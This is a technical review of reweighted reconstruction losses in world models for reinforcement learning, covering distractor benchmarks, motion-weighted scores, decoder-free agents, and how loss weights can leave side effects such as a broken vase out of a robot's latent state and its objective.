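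A discriminator could instead look at several frames, or at the actions as well as the images. It could then detect a ball that reverses direction for no reason, even though any single frame might look like normal Pong. Lu and colleagues saw this error when they tested the Simulus world model. The discriminator would still have trouble with errors that are consistent over time, such as a ball that moves smoothly to the wrong end of the paddle.

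Recent video world models often make similar mistakes. In *Walk through Paintings* (2026), a square block changes shape while a robot handles it, an error the paper attributes mainly to the underlying video generator. *WorldProbe* (2026) reports that models can produce plausible frames while failing to track what changed and why. When the camera returns to an earlier view, they often preserve the general layout but not the details of the objects.

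*Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) examines what happens when an object leaves the view and comes back. Good picture quality did not show whether the object would return in the right position and condition. When the object was supposed to change in place, for example, the overall visual quality score fell by only 0.029, even though the changed object became noticeably worse. A model can therefore get an object wrong with hardly any effect on a score for the whole picture. The tests compare complete systems, so they can't show how much the training losses contribute.

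## Whether existing tests show that the right things were weighted

Much of the evidence for reweighting comes from experiments in which researchers play a distracting video behind a simulated robot and compare the returns of agents trained with and without the new method. Supporters take a higher return as a sign that the method weighted the right pixels. Critics reply that the researchers had already decided which pixels were irrelevant when they added the video.

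### How distractor benchmarks are built

The DeepMind Control tasks normally have a fixed camera, constant light and a plain background. Everything that changes in the picture is related to the task, so the tasks can't show whether an agent filters anything out. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) adds three kinds of visual change and leaves the physics unchanged. The camera can move around the scene, the colours of all the bodies can drift, and a video can play in the background. Each episode starts at a random frame of one of up to 60 clips, which then plays forwards and backwards to avoid cuts.

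Agents trained without these changes did fairly well with new colours, less well with new camera positions, and badly with unfamiliar backgrounds. The best agents lost half their score when a background video was blended in at less than a tenth of full strength. Two families of agents that did about equally well on the original tasks performed differently on the distracting ones, so the suite measures something that the original tasks don't.

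The driving-video backgrounds are simpler. *AD3* replaces the background with grey clips from the "driving car" category of Kinetics, a large video collection, and Hutson and colleagues use 2,000 frames from the same category. Because the clips are grey, colour alone may help an agent pick out the robot.

In these tests, the distractor is irrelevant by construction. Kim and colleagues state the usual assumption formally. They split the state of the world into a relevant part $s^+$ and an irrelevant part $s^-$, and assume that the reward and the next relevant state depend only on the relevant part and the action $a$:

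$$r = R(s^+, a), \qquad s^+_{\text{next}} \sim T(\,\cdot \mid s^+, a).$$

Under this assumption, a car in the video can never hit the robot or change its reward, whereas a person walking past a real robot arm could do both.

### Ignoring a backdrop and finding an object

A rule that gave full weight to the foreground and almost none to the background would do very well on these benchmarks, even though it uses no information about the task. Nothing in the background ever matters in these tests, so a model can lose points for storing too much of it but not for storing too little.

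The designers also had to judge relevance themselves. Stone and colleagues made the floor partly or wholly transparent in most tasks so that the videos would be visible, but kept it solid for the cheetah and the walker because those tasks need it. Kim and colleagues first left the floor out of their cheetah mask, so specialists working on the same simulated animal made different choices about whether the floor was relevant.

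Success is somewhat stronger evidence for a method that learns its own weights than for one that is given masks, because a method that learns them must at least have separated the robot from the video. But it could have done so using any of several cues, since the video doesn't respond to the agent's actions or help predict reward.

Hutson and colleagues remove one of these cues by using predictable backgrounds that depend on the agent's actions. Denoised MDP's return on Cheetah Run was 397 with driving videos but 7 with the predictable backgrounds. DreamerPro's return on Hopper Stand fell about as sharply. Each average comes from only three runs, but the differences are too large to be mostly noise. Both methods had learned to ignore one kind of background, but that ability didn't carry over to another.

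A few tests come closer to measuring whether a method can find what matters. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) introduces DMC-Subtle, a version of the control tasks in which the important objects are smaller. In the Reacher task, for example, the target that the arm must touch is a third of its original size. The difficulty is in storing the target at all, so an agent can't solve the task just by ignoring a backdrop. But the reward depends on the target throughout training, so the test can't show what happens to an object that becomes important later.

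### Scores with weights of their own

Researchers who evaluate predicted videos instead of returns have to choose a score, and the score can favour some pixels too. The motion-weighted error in *ACWM-Phys*, a 2026 benchmark of robot videos, is a clear example. For each pixel $i$, it takes the largest change from the first frame that occurs at any time $t$ in the real video,

$$m_i = \max_t |x_{t,i} - x_{1,i}|,$$

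and gives the pixel the weight $w_i = 0.01 + m_i$. (For a colour image, it takes the largest change in any colour channel.) The score is the weighted average of the squared errors,

$$\frac{\sum_{t,i} w_i\,(\hat{x}_{t,i} - x_{t,i})^2}{\sum_{t,i} w_i}.$$

These weights serve the same purpose as motion weights in training, and they can reveal errors that a plain average hides. On ropes longer than those in training, the plain error of the benchmark's model rose by about half, while its motion-weighted error rose almost fivefold.

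But the same weights can hide the fact that a still object is missing from the reconstruction. Suppose a greyscale video has 10,000 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. A gripper moves across 400 of them and changes each by up to 0.5, so those pixels have a weight of 0.51. A cup covers another 100 pixels and never moves, so its pixels have a weight of 0.01, like the rest of the background. The cup's brightness differs from the table's by 0.5.

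Model A draws the gripper slightly better than Model B does, but it leaves out the cup and draws the table in its place. Model B draws the cup. Both models draw everything else perfectly, and each makes the same errors in every frame.

| | Model A (no cup) | Model B (cup kept) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error per gripper pixel | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| Squared error per cup pixel | 0.25 | 0 |
| Plain average error | 0.0029 | 0.00048 |
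| Motion-weighted error | 0.0076 | 0.0082 |

Model A is six times worse on the plain average but about 6% better on the motion-weighted score, even though a robot that used Model A to plan how to pick up the cup would fail. This score penalizes losing the whole cup only as much as a 0.0012 rise in the gripper's squared error.

The score also penalizes motion that is absent from the real video too lightly. Its weights come only from the real video, so if a model makes a still block slide across the table, the pixels involved keep their weight of 0.01.

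Something similar may have happened in one of the benchmark's tests, in which a robot pushes cubes. When the number of cubes or their positions differed from training, cubes occasionally vanished from the predicted videos. The plain error rose slightly, from 0.00292 to 0.00295, but the motion-weighted error fell by a third, from 0.0114 to 0.0075. The two sets of videos contain different amounts of motion, so the vanishing cubes may not explain the fall. Still, anyone who looked only at the motion-weighted error would think the model did better on unfamiliar scenes. *ACWM-Phys* reports both errors, so readers can see that they moved in opposite directions.

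Motion-weighted training has a built-in advantage on this score. CAER's mixed results had a related problem, since much of one of its gains came from a measure that rewards any extra motion.

### Keeping the model and changing the reward

Giving a model a new task is a better test of whether it stored the right things. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) did this in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* with MuZero, which learns its model by predicting rewards, values and actions. They trained one version in the ordinary way and another with an added image reconstruction loss. If predicting rewards makes a model too specialised, the added loss should help most when the reward changes.

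They tested two kinds of change. In Procgen, a set of 16 video games, the agent had to play new levels with the same rules and rewards. In Meta-World, it learned 10 or 45 robot-arm tasks and then had to do different ones.

| Test | MuZero | MuZero with image loss |
|---|---|---|
| New Procgen levels, normalised score | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| New arm tasks after training on 10, no practice | 26.5% | 25.0% |
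| New arm tasks after training on 45, no practice | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| New arm tasks after training on 10, with practice | 94.1% | 97.5% |
| New arm tasks after training on 45, with practice | 76.7% | 81.7% |

The image loss helped on new levels but made almost no difference on new tasks before practice. After practice, success rates were a few points higher with it. But when Anand and colleagues added up the success each agent missed over the whole practice period, the image loss gave no benefit, and they concluded that it didn't help transfer to new tasks.

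This supports task-driven models less than it may seem to. An agent facing a new task has to discover what earns reward, and Anand and colleagues suspect that this exploration may be the main obstacle, regardless of what information the model has stored. They also suspect that the training data covered too little outside the old tasks and that the reward-based losses overemphasised features that mattered for those tasks.

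Their image loss is a form of reweighting. They worried that an average over all pixels would let the decoder concentrate on the easy parts, so they added the largest error of any single pixel. The earlier grey image, with one latent number to store either the room's light or the ball, shows the effect of adding the largest squared error to the average squared error. Storing the light gives an average of about 0.0002 and a maximum of 0.25, for a total of about 0.25. Storing the ball gives an average and a maximum of about 0.0025 each, for a total of 0.005, so the best model now stores the ball without anyone having to mark it. The loss would also give extra weight to a single flickering pixel that the model can't predict.

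*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study with a cleaner design. Agents first explore without a task, driven by rewards for things like surprise or novelty, so the task reward doesn't shape the world model during this stage. The researchers then train new networks to choose actions for a task. They compare DreamerV3, which reconstructs images, with two decoder-free versions of Dreamer that predict features computed by the encoder.

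Reconstruction worked best when agents used camera images and had no practice on the new task. The versions without a decoder did well when agents received joint readings instead of images, and were competitive after practice. The largest gain from practice came in a version of the survival game Crafter, where a DreamerV3 agent that had explored for novelty scored 15.8 after 500,000 steps on the task. An agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 after the same number of steps and needed about 3.1 million to catch up.

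These results support uniform reconstruction as a default when the future task is unknown, at least for images without distracting backgrounds. They don't test reweighting, and the three versions differ in other ways besides whether they have a decoder.

In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, Vakalis (2026) directly examines what a model stores. In her main experiments, a Dreamer-style model learns from images that are affected by four hidden quantities and a large distractor. She then freezes the model and tries to recover the four quantities from its latent state with a linear readout. The result is an $R^2$, which is 1 if the readout recovers all their variation and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average.

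A model that also learned to predict one value, a fixed mixture of the four quantities, had an $R^2$ of only 0.10, compared with 0.765 for a model that learned to predict all four. Increasing the weight on the single value didn't make the model store any other mixtures. When Vakalis increased the number of independent mixtures from one to four, the number of independent directions the model stored also rose from one to four.

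Weighting the reward loss more heavily is a problem if the task may change, because it makes the model store what the current reward depends on but not what a different reward would need. In another environment, where all four quantities were plainly visible in every frame, the model stored them with reconstruction alone. The experiments use simple linear mixtures, and the model could learn more from a real reward that depends on the scene in a more complicated way.

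Equal returns can also hide differences of this kind. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, 2026) compared two standard agents without world models on a navigation task, one that learned values and one that learned a policy directly. The agents performed about equally well but had learned to ignore different distinctions between situations, which affected how well they transferred to other tasks.

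### Whether the decoder is worth repairing

Improving the reconstruction loss would be misplaced effort if an agent did just as well without a decoder. Until recently, most agents without a decoder did worse on Crafter. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) removes DreamerV3's decoder and trains the model to predict the encoder's embedding of the next image. The table shows results after a million steps.

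| Agent | Decoder | Crafter score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Yes | 14.5 ± 1.6% | 11.7 ± 1.9 |
| Dreamer-CDP | No | 16.2 ± 2.1% | 9.8 ± 0.4 |
| MuDreamer, which predicts actions and values | No | 7.3 ± 2.6% | 5.6 ± 1.6 |
| DreamerPro | No | 4.7 ± 0.5% | – |
| Dreamer-CDP without embedding prediction | No | 3.2 ± 1.2% | – |

Dreamer-CDP matches DreamerV3 but doesn't clearly beat it, because the difference between their scores isn't statistically significant. The Crafter score also has its own weighting. Reaching a new achievement in 1% of games raises the score more than improving an old one from 90% to 100%. DreamerV3 is ahead on total reward, which has no such weighting. A version of Dreamer that replays some experiences more often than others scored 19.4%, so choosing the training data well helped more than removing the decoder.

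Morihira and colleagues found a similar balance on robot tasks. Their agent, which has no decoder, was competitive with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on 20 control tasks and 50 Meta-World tasks. It trained 1.59 times faster than DreamerV3 and did much better on the tasks with shrunken objects.

Its loss may explain that last result. The model makes a list of features from its latent state and compares it with the encoder's embedding of the same image. If $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between feature $i$ of one list and feature $j$ of the other, the loss is

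$$\sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \alpha \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2.$$

The first term makes matching features agree, and the second discourages different features from carrying the same information. Correlations ignore scale, so a feature that describes a tiny target counts as much as one that describes the whole background, unlike in the pixel loss. This in effect reweights the image too, but by feature instead of by pixel. The encoder still needs to have a feature for the target.

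In *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) train an agent to predict the next embedding with a similar loss. With models of equal size and five runs per task, the agent matched DreamerV3 on the control tasks and clearly beat it on four tasks that require remembering the layout of 3D rooms. When trained to match the current embedding instead, it lost nearly all the gain. So the advantage seems to come from predicting ahead, and removing the decoder isn't enough.

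The Dreamer versions without decoders all still practise in imagined latent states, so Islam and Huber go too far in defending the decoder when they say that methods without one sacrifice the ability to imagine and plan. These versions do lose a picture that people can inspect, but researchers can partly recover it. Bredis and colleagues trained a separate decoder on the frozen latent states to see what the states contained. In the pictures from their own model, the important objects stayed visible over time, while in those from DreamerV3 some appeared briefly and then faded.

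An agent no longer needs a decoder to do well on standard tasks. The better arguments for improving one come from Keller and colleagues' results with unfamiliar tasks and camera images, and from the rare-reward task that Kim and colleagues' agent learned with masks while TD-MPC2 and DreamerPro failed. But none of the three 2026 papers that introduce decoder-free agents compares its agent with one whose decoder was trained on a reweighted loss. An obvious next step would be to run Kim and colleagues' agent on the tasks with shrunken objects.

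### A test with a second task

A more decisive test would fix the weights first and then reveal a task that depends on something that received little weight. Suppose a robot arm's first task is to push a red block, and the weight map gives a green block on the same table only the floor weight of 0.1. After training, the researchers reveal a second task, which is to push the green block into a corner.

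All the models should learn from the same recordings, in which the arm should sometimes bump into the green block so that the models can learn something about it. One model would use the weights under test, another would use equal weights, and a third would give the green block extra weight from the start, to show the best result one could hope for.

The first measurement is how well a simple readout can recover the green block's position from the frozen latent state. The earlier bit-allocation rule roughly predicts that cutting the position's weight to 0.1 lowers the best possible $R^2$ only from 0.999 to 0.99 if equal weights would give the position five bits, but from 0.75 to 0 if they would give it one bit. The researchers should therefore repeat the test with models of several sizes. As Vakalis points out, a failed readout doesn't prove that the information is gone, because it might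 be stored in a form that a simple readout can't recover.

The second measurement is how fast the agent learns the new task. Keller and colleagues' procedure suits this well. They discard the old networks for choosing actions and predicting reward, train new ones briefly with the world model frozen, and then train everything on the new task. Discarding the old networks matters because a skilled old policy could make up for a poor model. Every agent should also get the same amount of practice inside the frozen model, because in Keller and colleagues' survival game, too much practice made the agent adapt worse afterwards.

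The two measurements can disagree in informative ways. If the block's position is easy to read but the agent learns slowly, the model may encode where the block is without predicting how it moves when pushed. The neglect did little lasting damage if the position is unreadable but the agent learns quickly once the model resumes training.

Three runs per method, the number in several of the experiments above, would be too few. In one of Vakalis's experiments, it was borderline whether a model would store a quantity by a particular route, and 9 of 20 otherwise identical training runs passed her threshold. At that rate, three runs would all pass or all fail about a quarter of the time, and that agreement could look like a firm result.

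No reweighting paper appears to have tested its weights on a second task that depends on different objects. Hutson and colleagues changed a walker's task from running to standing, which needs the same body and ground, and Lu and colleagues froze their world models but kept the same game of Pong. The second task should also be based on an object drawn at random from the scene, including objects that never moved in the first task. If the designers of the weights choose the object, they may pick one they had already thought to give extra weight.

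## Whether reweighting solves the specification problem or moves it

Suppose someone rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands on the quickest route. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because the reward depends only on the box. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) use this example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to argue that an objective about one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so an agent may do serious damage for a tiny gain. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but probably can't list everything else the robot might break.

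This is one form of the specification problem, the difficulty of stating an objective so that a system optimising it does what people meant. Some argue that reweighting makes the problem easier, because identifying what matters takes less work than writing a reward that covers it. Others argue that choosing the weights is the same problem at an earlier stage, where mistakes are harder to notice.

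### How weights become part of the objective

The argument that reweighting only moves the problem has three steps.

1. An agent that plans in a world model compares outcomes by their latent states, so it can't prefer one outcome to another if their latent states are the same.
2. The weights in the reconstruction loss help determine which differences between outcomes the latent state records.
3. Whoever sets the weights therefore rules out some objectives, possibly before anyone has stated one.

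In symbols, let $\phi$ be the encoder, let $x$ and $x'$ be images of two outcomes, and let $J$ be any objective computed from latent states. Then

$$\phi(x) = \phi(x') \quad\Rightarrow\quad J(\phi(x)) = J(\phi(x')).$$

The argument applies most strictly to zero weights. With enough capacity and training, a model still learns to reconstruct every pixel that has a positive weight, and other losses can preserve a feature that the image loss neglects.

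The same argument applies to the ordinary loss, so it gives no reason to prefer equal weights. Equal weights can rule out objectives about a small ball even if nobody decided that the ball was unimportant. It is more useful to compare the people or procedures that could choose the weights, and the mistakes each is likely to make.

### A cup beside a vase

Suppose a robot receives a goal image of a cup on a shelf beside a vase. The vase is already there, so the robot only has to add the cup. Two plans would put the cup in exactly the right place. The direct one takes 4 seconds but knocks the vase onto the floor, while a detour takes 6 seconds and leaves the vase standing.

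Suppose the latent state contains two numbers: the cup's distance from its place on the shelf, and a 1 if the vase is standing or a 0 if it is not. The robot minimises the squared distance between the final latent state and that of the goal image, plus a penalty of 0.01 per second. If the vase's pixels have zero weight, the reconstruction loss does not train the model to keep the second number.

| Latent state | Cost of direct plan | Cost of detour | Robot's choice |
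|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and vase | 1 + 0.04 = 1.04 | 0 + 0.06 = 0.06 | Detour |
| Cup only | 0 + 0.04 = 0.04 | 0 + 0.06 = 0.06 | Direct plan |

If the latent state represents only the cup, both plans end at zero distance from the goal, so the planner picks the one that is two seconds faster.

The person who supplied the goal image made no mistake, because the image shows an intact vase. The encoder lost that part of the request when it converted the image into a latent state.

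The loss weight on the cup's pixels may partly protect the vase. If the cup could bump into the vase, the model may have to store where the vase stands to predict the cup's movement, and the two plans would then end in different latent states. But a cracked vase blocks the cup just as well as an intact one, so the model still wouldn't need to record the crack.

### Why a later penalty may not help

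A natural repair is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings. Amodei and colleagues consider penalising the distance between the present state and the starting state, but reject this because the robot would then resist every change, including changes that people make. A better version compares the result of the robot's plan with what would happen if the robot did nothing. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), most approaches at the time used this kind of comparison.

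If the robot measures this change in its latent states, the penalty is

$$k\,d\big(\phi(x_{\text{plan}}),\,\phi(x_{\text{idle}})\big),$$

where $d$ is a distance and $k$ sets the strength. In the cup-only latent state, moving the cup adds the same amount to both plans and breaking the vase adds nothing. Raising $k$ multiplies that zero by a larger number.

Amodei and colleagues warn that such penalties may depend heavily on how the agent represents its surroundings. A spinning fan, for example, could count as constant or as constantly changing. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) extends this warning to several other remedies, such as revising the policy or restricting what the agent may alter. All of them "rely heavily on the fidelity of agent's state representation", and that representation often contains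 only features relevant to the assigned task, which is the kind of representation reweighting tries to produce.

Suppose a person gives the robot feedback instead, deducting 10 points whenever it breaks a vase. A vase is on the shelf in 20% of rooms, but the robot's latent state doesn't record whether one is there. The best prediction for the direct plan is then a loss of 2 points in every room. If the detour loses fewer than 2 points, the robot takes it everywhere, including the 80% of rooms without a vase. If the detour loses more, the robot breaks every vase. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that an agent with outside feedback may only need to observe the conditions that lead to a side effect. Here that would mean recording whether a vase is present.

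These failures depend on the encoder no longer learning. If training continues and the reward loss includes the penalty, errors in predicting the penalty train the encoder to represent the vase. A penalty can therefore repair the representation if it is added early enough and the training data contain enough broken vases.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) is an apparent counterexample, because its penalty uses very little information about the scene. The agent plays SafeLife, a game based on the Game of Life cellular automaton. The penalty encourages it to preserve its ability to pursue an auxiliary reward, which is a single number from an autoencoder trained during random exploration. Although nobody chose that reward to protect particular things, the penalty can discourage damage, at least in a game where one disturbance can spread across the board. But it helps only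 if the damage changes the agent's ability to pursue that reward, and breaking a vase in a quiet room might not change it.

### Who decides under each remedy

The table names who or what decides under each remedy, and what they tend to neglect.

| Training loss | Who or what decides | What may go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Size and contrast in the image | Small or faint things |
| Object masks | The person who lists the objects | Things that person didn't think of |
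| Motion weights | Movement in the training videos | Still things, such as a vase that nobody has touched |
| Action-effect weights | The model's predictions of what actions change | Things the agent can't affect, and effects the model hasn't learned |
| Policy or value weights | The agent's current policy or value function | Things the policy or value function hasn't learned to use |
| Heavier reward loss | The reward designer | Things the reward doesn't depend on |
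| Perceptual loss | People who labelled photographs or compared image patches | Details that hardly change the network's features |
| Adversarial loss | A second network and its training images | Objects that appear in few images |

Moving the decision about which pixels matter can be an improvement. The labeller usually knows what the robot is for, while the people who compared image patches for a perceptual loss knew nothing about it. A labeller can also correct a mistaken list in minutes, but a policy that sets the weights can keep giving low weight to details it wrongly ignores.

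Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, found the same pattern in a review of more than 100 papers on robot learning. Methods that don't require people to list features usually require something else from them. One family of methods trains on many tasks so that the robot can adapt quickly to a new one, but someone has to know roughly which tasks will come up. This, they write, "brings us back to the specification problem". Other methods need a designer to choose a substitute task that will teach the robot useful features, and the review gives image reconstruction as one example.

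Bobu and colleagues also define what it would mean for a robot's representation to match a person's. If $\phi_R(s)$ and $\phi_H(s)$ are the robot's and the person's representations of situation $s$, the degree of alignment is

$$\psi = -\min_F \sum_s \left\lVert F^{\top}\phi_R(s) - \phi_H(s) \right\rVert^2 - \lambda \dim(\phi_R).$$

The first term measures how well a linear map $F$ can recover the person's representation from the robot's. The second penalises the number of dimensions in the robot's representation, to keep out irrelevant features.

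In the shelf example, suppose the cup is coded as 1 if it is in place and −1 if it is elsewhere, and the vase as 1 if it is standing and −1 if it is broken, which gives four situations. The person cares about both objects. If the robot represents only the cup, the best linear map guesses 0 for the vase and is wrong by 1 in each situation, so $\psi = -4 - \lambda$. If it represents both, $\psi = -2\lambda$. Representing the vase therefore makes the robot better aligned only when $\lambda$ is below 4. Someone has to choose $\lambda$, and a designer who worries a lot about irrelevant detail could choose a value that excludes the vase.

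### Weights that inherit the reward's omissions

Deriving relevance from the reward seems to avoid an extra decision, since a reward-trained agent needs a reward anyway. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with VIBES, which replaces the part of Dreamer that learns the world model. VIBES removes pixel reconstruction and trains the latent state to predict the reward and the next latent state. The latent state's fixed capacity encourages the model to discard everything else. Freed and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on the Distracting Control Suite and extend the method to realistic-looking robot manipulation tasks.

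Suppose the reward for the shelf task depends only on the cup. A latent state that contains only the cup's position predicts this reward, and it also predicts its own next value as long as the vase doesn't get in the way. A model that leaves out the vase therefore succeeds by the method's own standard, which treats anything that makes no difference to the reward as irrelevant.

The designer's omission then means that the robot gets no penalty for breaking the vase and that its latent state may lack the information a better reward would need. An agent trained with a full image loss can also go unpenalized for breaking the vase but still keep that information in its latent state. The heavier reward loss of Ma and colleagues falls between these cases, because it keeps the image loss and so gives the latent state some chance of encoding the vase.

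Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, explain why the second effect matters. In their mathematical model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, but the agent's reward covers only $J$ of them, and resources are limited. They give exact conditions under which optimising any incomplete reward for long enough makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. Letting the reward refer to the full state, or letting the person update the reward over time, can lead to better outcomes. Both changes become harder if the agent's latent state has already lost the attributes that the first reward left out.

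### Pointing can be easier than writing a reward

Pointing seems to save people a lot of work. Kim and colleagues needed at most ten labelled images per task for their masks. *MaskWAM* (2026) gives a robot model a mask of the target object in the first video frame, and reports that this guides the model much better than words alone. A mask identifies the target even when a cluttered scene contains several objects that fit an instruction like "pick up the cup".

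Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, reduce the work further by having a language model choose the relevant objects. A person describes the task in a sentence. GPT-4 decides whether each type of object or colour matters, and a program then produces an image showing only the chosen objects. A policy learns from these images to imitate demonstrations.

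They compared this with having 18 people select the features by hand. The tasks were picking up, rotating or sweeping objects in a simulator with 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures. Policies based on the language model's choices performed about as well as those based on people's choices, and using the language model took far less of people's time (p < 0.001). Both did better than ordinary imitation with the same number of demonstrations, from 10 to 50.

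The sweeping tasks come closest to the vase example. In one, the pan counted as relevant, but the instruction named it by saying to sweep a block without touching the pan. A person asking for a cup on a shelf would probably not mention the vase, and these tasks don't test whether a language model would add it. It might, since language models encode the fact that vases break. Peng and colleagues also assume that a program can outline each feature and words can describe it, which is harder for features like relative position.

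*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) measures how often a language model correctly identifies which parts of a scene are relevant to an instruction. A robot arm carries a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o marks which of 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. If the instruction is vague, GPT-5 first compares a demonstration with the shortest path to try to work out what the person meant.

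In the table, precision is the share of marked numbers that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant numbers that the model marked.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 |
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Vague, then clarified by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 |

Recall matters more than precision for avoiding side effects, because including an irrelevant number wastes some capacity, while missing a relevant one can leave out the vase. Recall was perfect with clear instructions, but with vague ones the model missed about a tenth of the relevant numbers. Clarifying the vague instructions improved precision but not recall, although the paper describes every measure as better. The scoring also counts a number as relevant only if the experimenters included it in the person's preferences, so it leaves out unspoken wishes, such as not spilling coffee on the carpet.

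A vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) can make a different kind of mistake. *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) shows such a model the first and fifth frames of a world model's prediction and asks which objects have vanished or changed unnaturally. The method treats these objects as distractors, because objects that were rare in the training data tend to behave implausibly in predictions. It could therefore also treat a vase as a distractor if vases were rare in the training data.

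People can also teach features one at a time by demonstrating what each one means. Bobu and colleagues describe an experiment in which this left a third as much mismatch with what people cared about as learning directly from raw observations did, but the advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) instead uses people's preferences to align a robot's visual representation with its user. This could reveal concerns that a person would forget to list, but only if the examples include them.

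### Checking the weights before training

Another advantage of a mask over a reward is that people can inspect it before training starts. If the vase is black in every training target, anyone who looks at a few of them can see that. A reward formula, however, may look reasonable and still lead to unexpected behaviour. Motion maps also exist before training, but weights from a policy keep changing, so there is no finished map to approve in advance.

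Bobu and colleagues support this kind of checking because a robot's behaviour rarely shows why it failed, and users of systems such as self-driving cars can't wait for a failure to find out.

However, seeing that the vase is missing helps only if the viewer realises that it matters. Kim and colleagues could see that their masks lacked the ground under the cheetah, and they still trained the agent with those masks. Peng and colleagues also tested letting people edit the language model's list before training, and the resulting policies performed about as well as those from the unedited lists. They still recommend this editing for high-stakes decisions and for fitting a robot to one person's wishes, which is sensible, but their results don't show that people catch serious omissions.

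It might help to show someone only the masked images and ask whether they could do the job safely from them alone. A person who would approve a list of objects without noticing that something is missing may notice it when they see a cheetah running through black space or a shelf whose vase has been masked out.

Good test scores are a weaker check. Lou and colleagues' model, which is trained to predict masks of only the robot and the objects it handles for the task, completed 98.3% of trials on the simulated benchmark LIBERO. That score measures whether the robot did the task, so a robot could score equally well while knocking over things the task didn't mention.

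### What a small weight preserves

As explained earlier, a weight floor protects least when capacity is scarce, which limits its apparent value as a compromise. Suppose the gripper, cup and vase vary independently and by equal amounts, and the gripper and cup each have a weight of 1 while the vase has a floor weight of 0.1. The earlier bit-allocation rule gives the share of the vase's variance that the latent state misses.

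| Bits for all three | Vase weight 1 | Vase weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 100% |
| 6 | 6% | 29% |
| 12 | 0.4% | 1.8% |

With the floor weight, the vase gets no bits until the total exceeds about 3.3, so with a total of 3 bits a penalty has nothing to act on. Above that threshold, even a poor record of the vase is useful, because a designer can make up for it with a stronger penalty.

The table's figures for the vase are probably too optimistic, because they assume that the vase changes as much as the cup. People try not to let robots break things during training, so the vase usually changes less. If it is standing in 99% of the images, its variance is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 if it were standing in half. At a given threshold, it therefore gets about 2.3 fewer bits even with a weight of 1, and about 4 fewer with the floor. If the vase never breaks in the training data, reweighting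 can't teach the model what a broken vase looks like.

Results from Pong also suggest that a floor may not be enough. Lu and colleagues reproduced world models that gave every pixel its ordinary weight, ten times this floor, yet DreamerV3 lost the ball and DIAMOND lost the player's paddle. The five models had roughly 10 million to 220 million parameters, so larger ones may do better.

Hwang and colleagues' results are more encouraging about partial neglect. They compared two ways of using a mask that marks each number $j$ in the robot's state $s$ as relevant ($m_j = 1$) or irrelevant ($m_j = 0$). One way sets the irrelevant numbers to zero. The other keeps them and adds a training loss,

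$$\sum_j (1 - m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)}) - r(s)\,\big|,$$

where $r$ is the learned reward and $s^{(j)}$ is the state after random noise is added to number $j$. This discourages the reward from depending on supposedly irrelevant numbers, but if the demonstrations strongly suggest that one of them matters, training can still use it.

With the language model's imperfect masks, setting numbers to zero worked poorly, especially with more demonstrations, while the softer method remained reliable. The researchers also measured how much reward a real robot arm lost by following the learned reward instead of the true one. Compared with a method that used language only as an input, the softer method reduced this loss by 59.4% with perfect masks and 44.8% with the language model's masks, so mask errors removed about a quarter of the benefit.

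Peng and colleagues found something similar when they gave the policy the full image alongside the masked one. With or without the full image, the policy handled new colours and added objects better than ordinary imitation did, so keeping the full image didn't undo the benefit of the mask.

In both experiments, the neglected information stayed in the system's input, so later training could still use it. With a world model, the policy receives only the latent state, so it cannot learn to use information missing from that state.

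### Correcting omissions later

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares specifying a reward to writing a contract. Economists accept that complete contracts are routinely impossible, and people often sign incomplete ones expecting to renegotiate when they know more. By this standard, a mask that leaves out the vase is acceptable if somebody can add the vase later with reasonable effort.

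The cheetah experiment supports this view, since marking the ground and training again recovered much of the lost performance. This kind of correction is much easier if the researchers have kept the original videos, because they can label the vase and retrain, which mostly takes computation. If they have kept only the latent states, they may have to collect new data. When many models share one frozen image compressor, fixing an omission in the compressor means retraining all the models built on it.

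Somebody also has to notice the omission, and side effects can be easy to miss if they don't stop the robot from finishing its task. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem discovered only after the product was in use in Asia. They add that user feedback is expensive to collect and may be late or biased. Robots can look for gaps in their own representations by checking for low confidence or for disagreement between several networks, but Bobu and colleagues say these signals are hard to distinguish from ordinary human error.

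Some corrections could carry over from one task to the next. Amodei and colleagues suggest learning a general penalty for side effects from many tasks, because a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Similarly, a household robot could have a standing list of people, pets and breakable things that always get substantial weight, and each new task would add its own objects. The list would still omit some things that matter, but adding a missing item would fix the omission for every later task.

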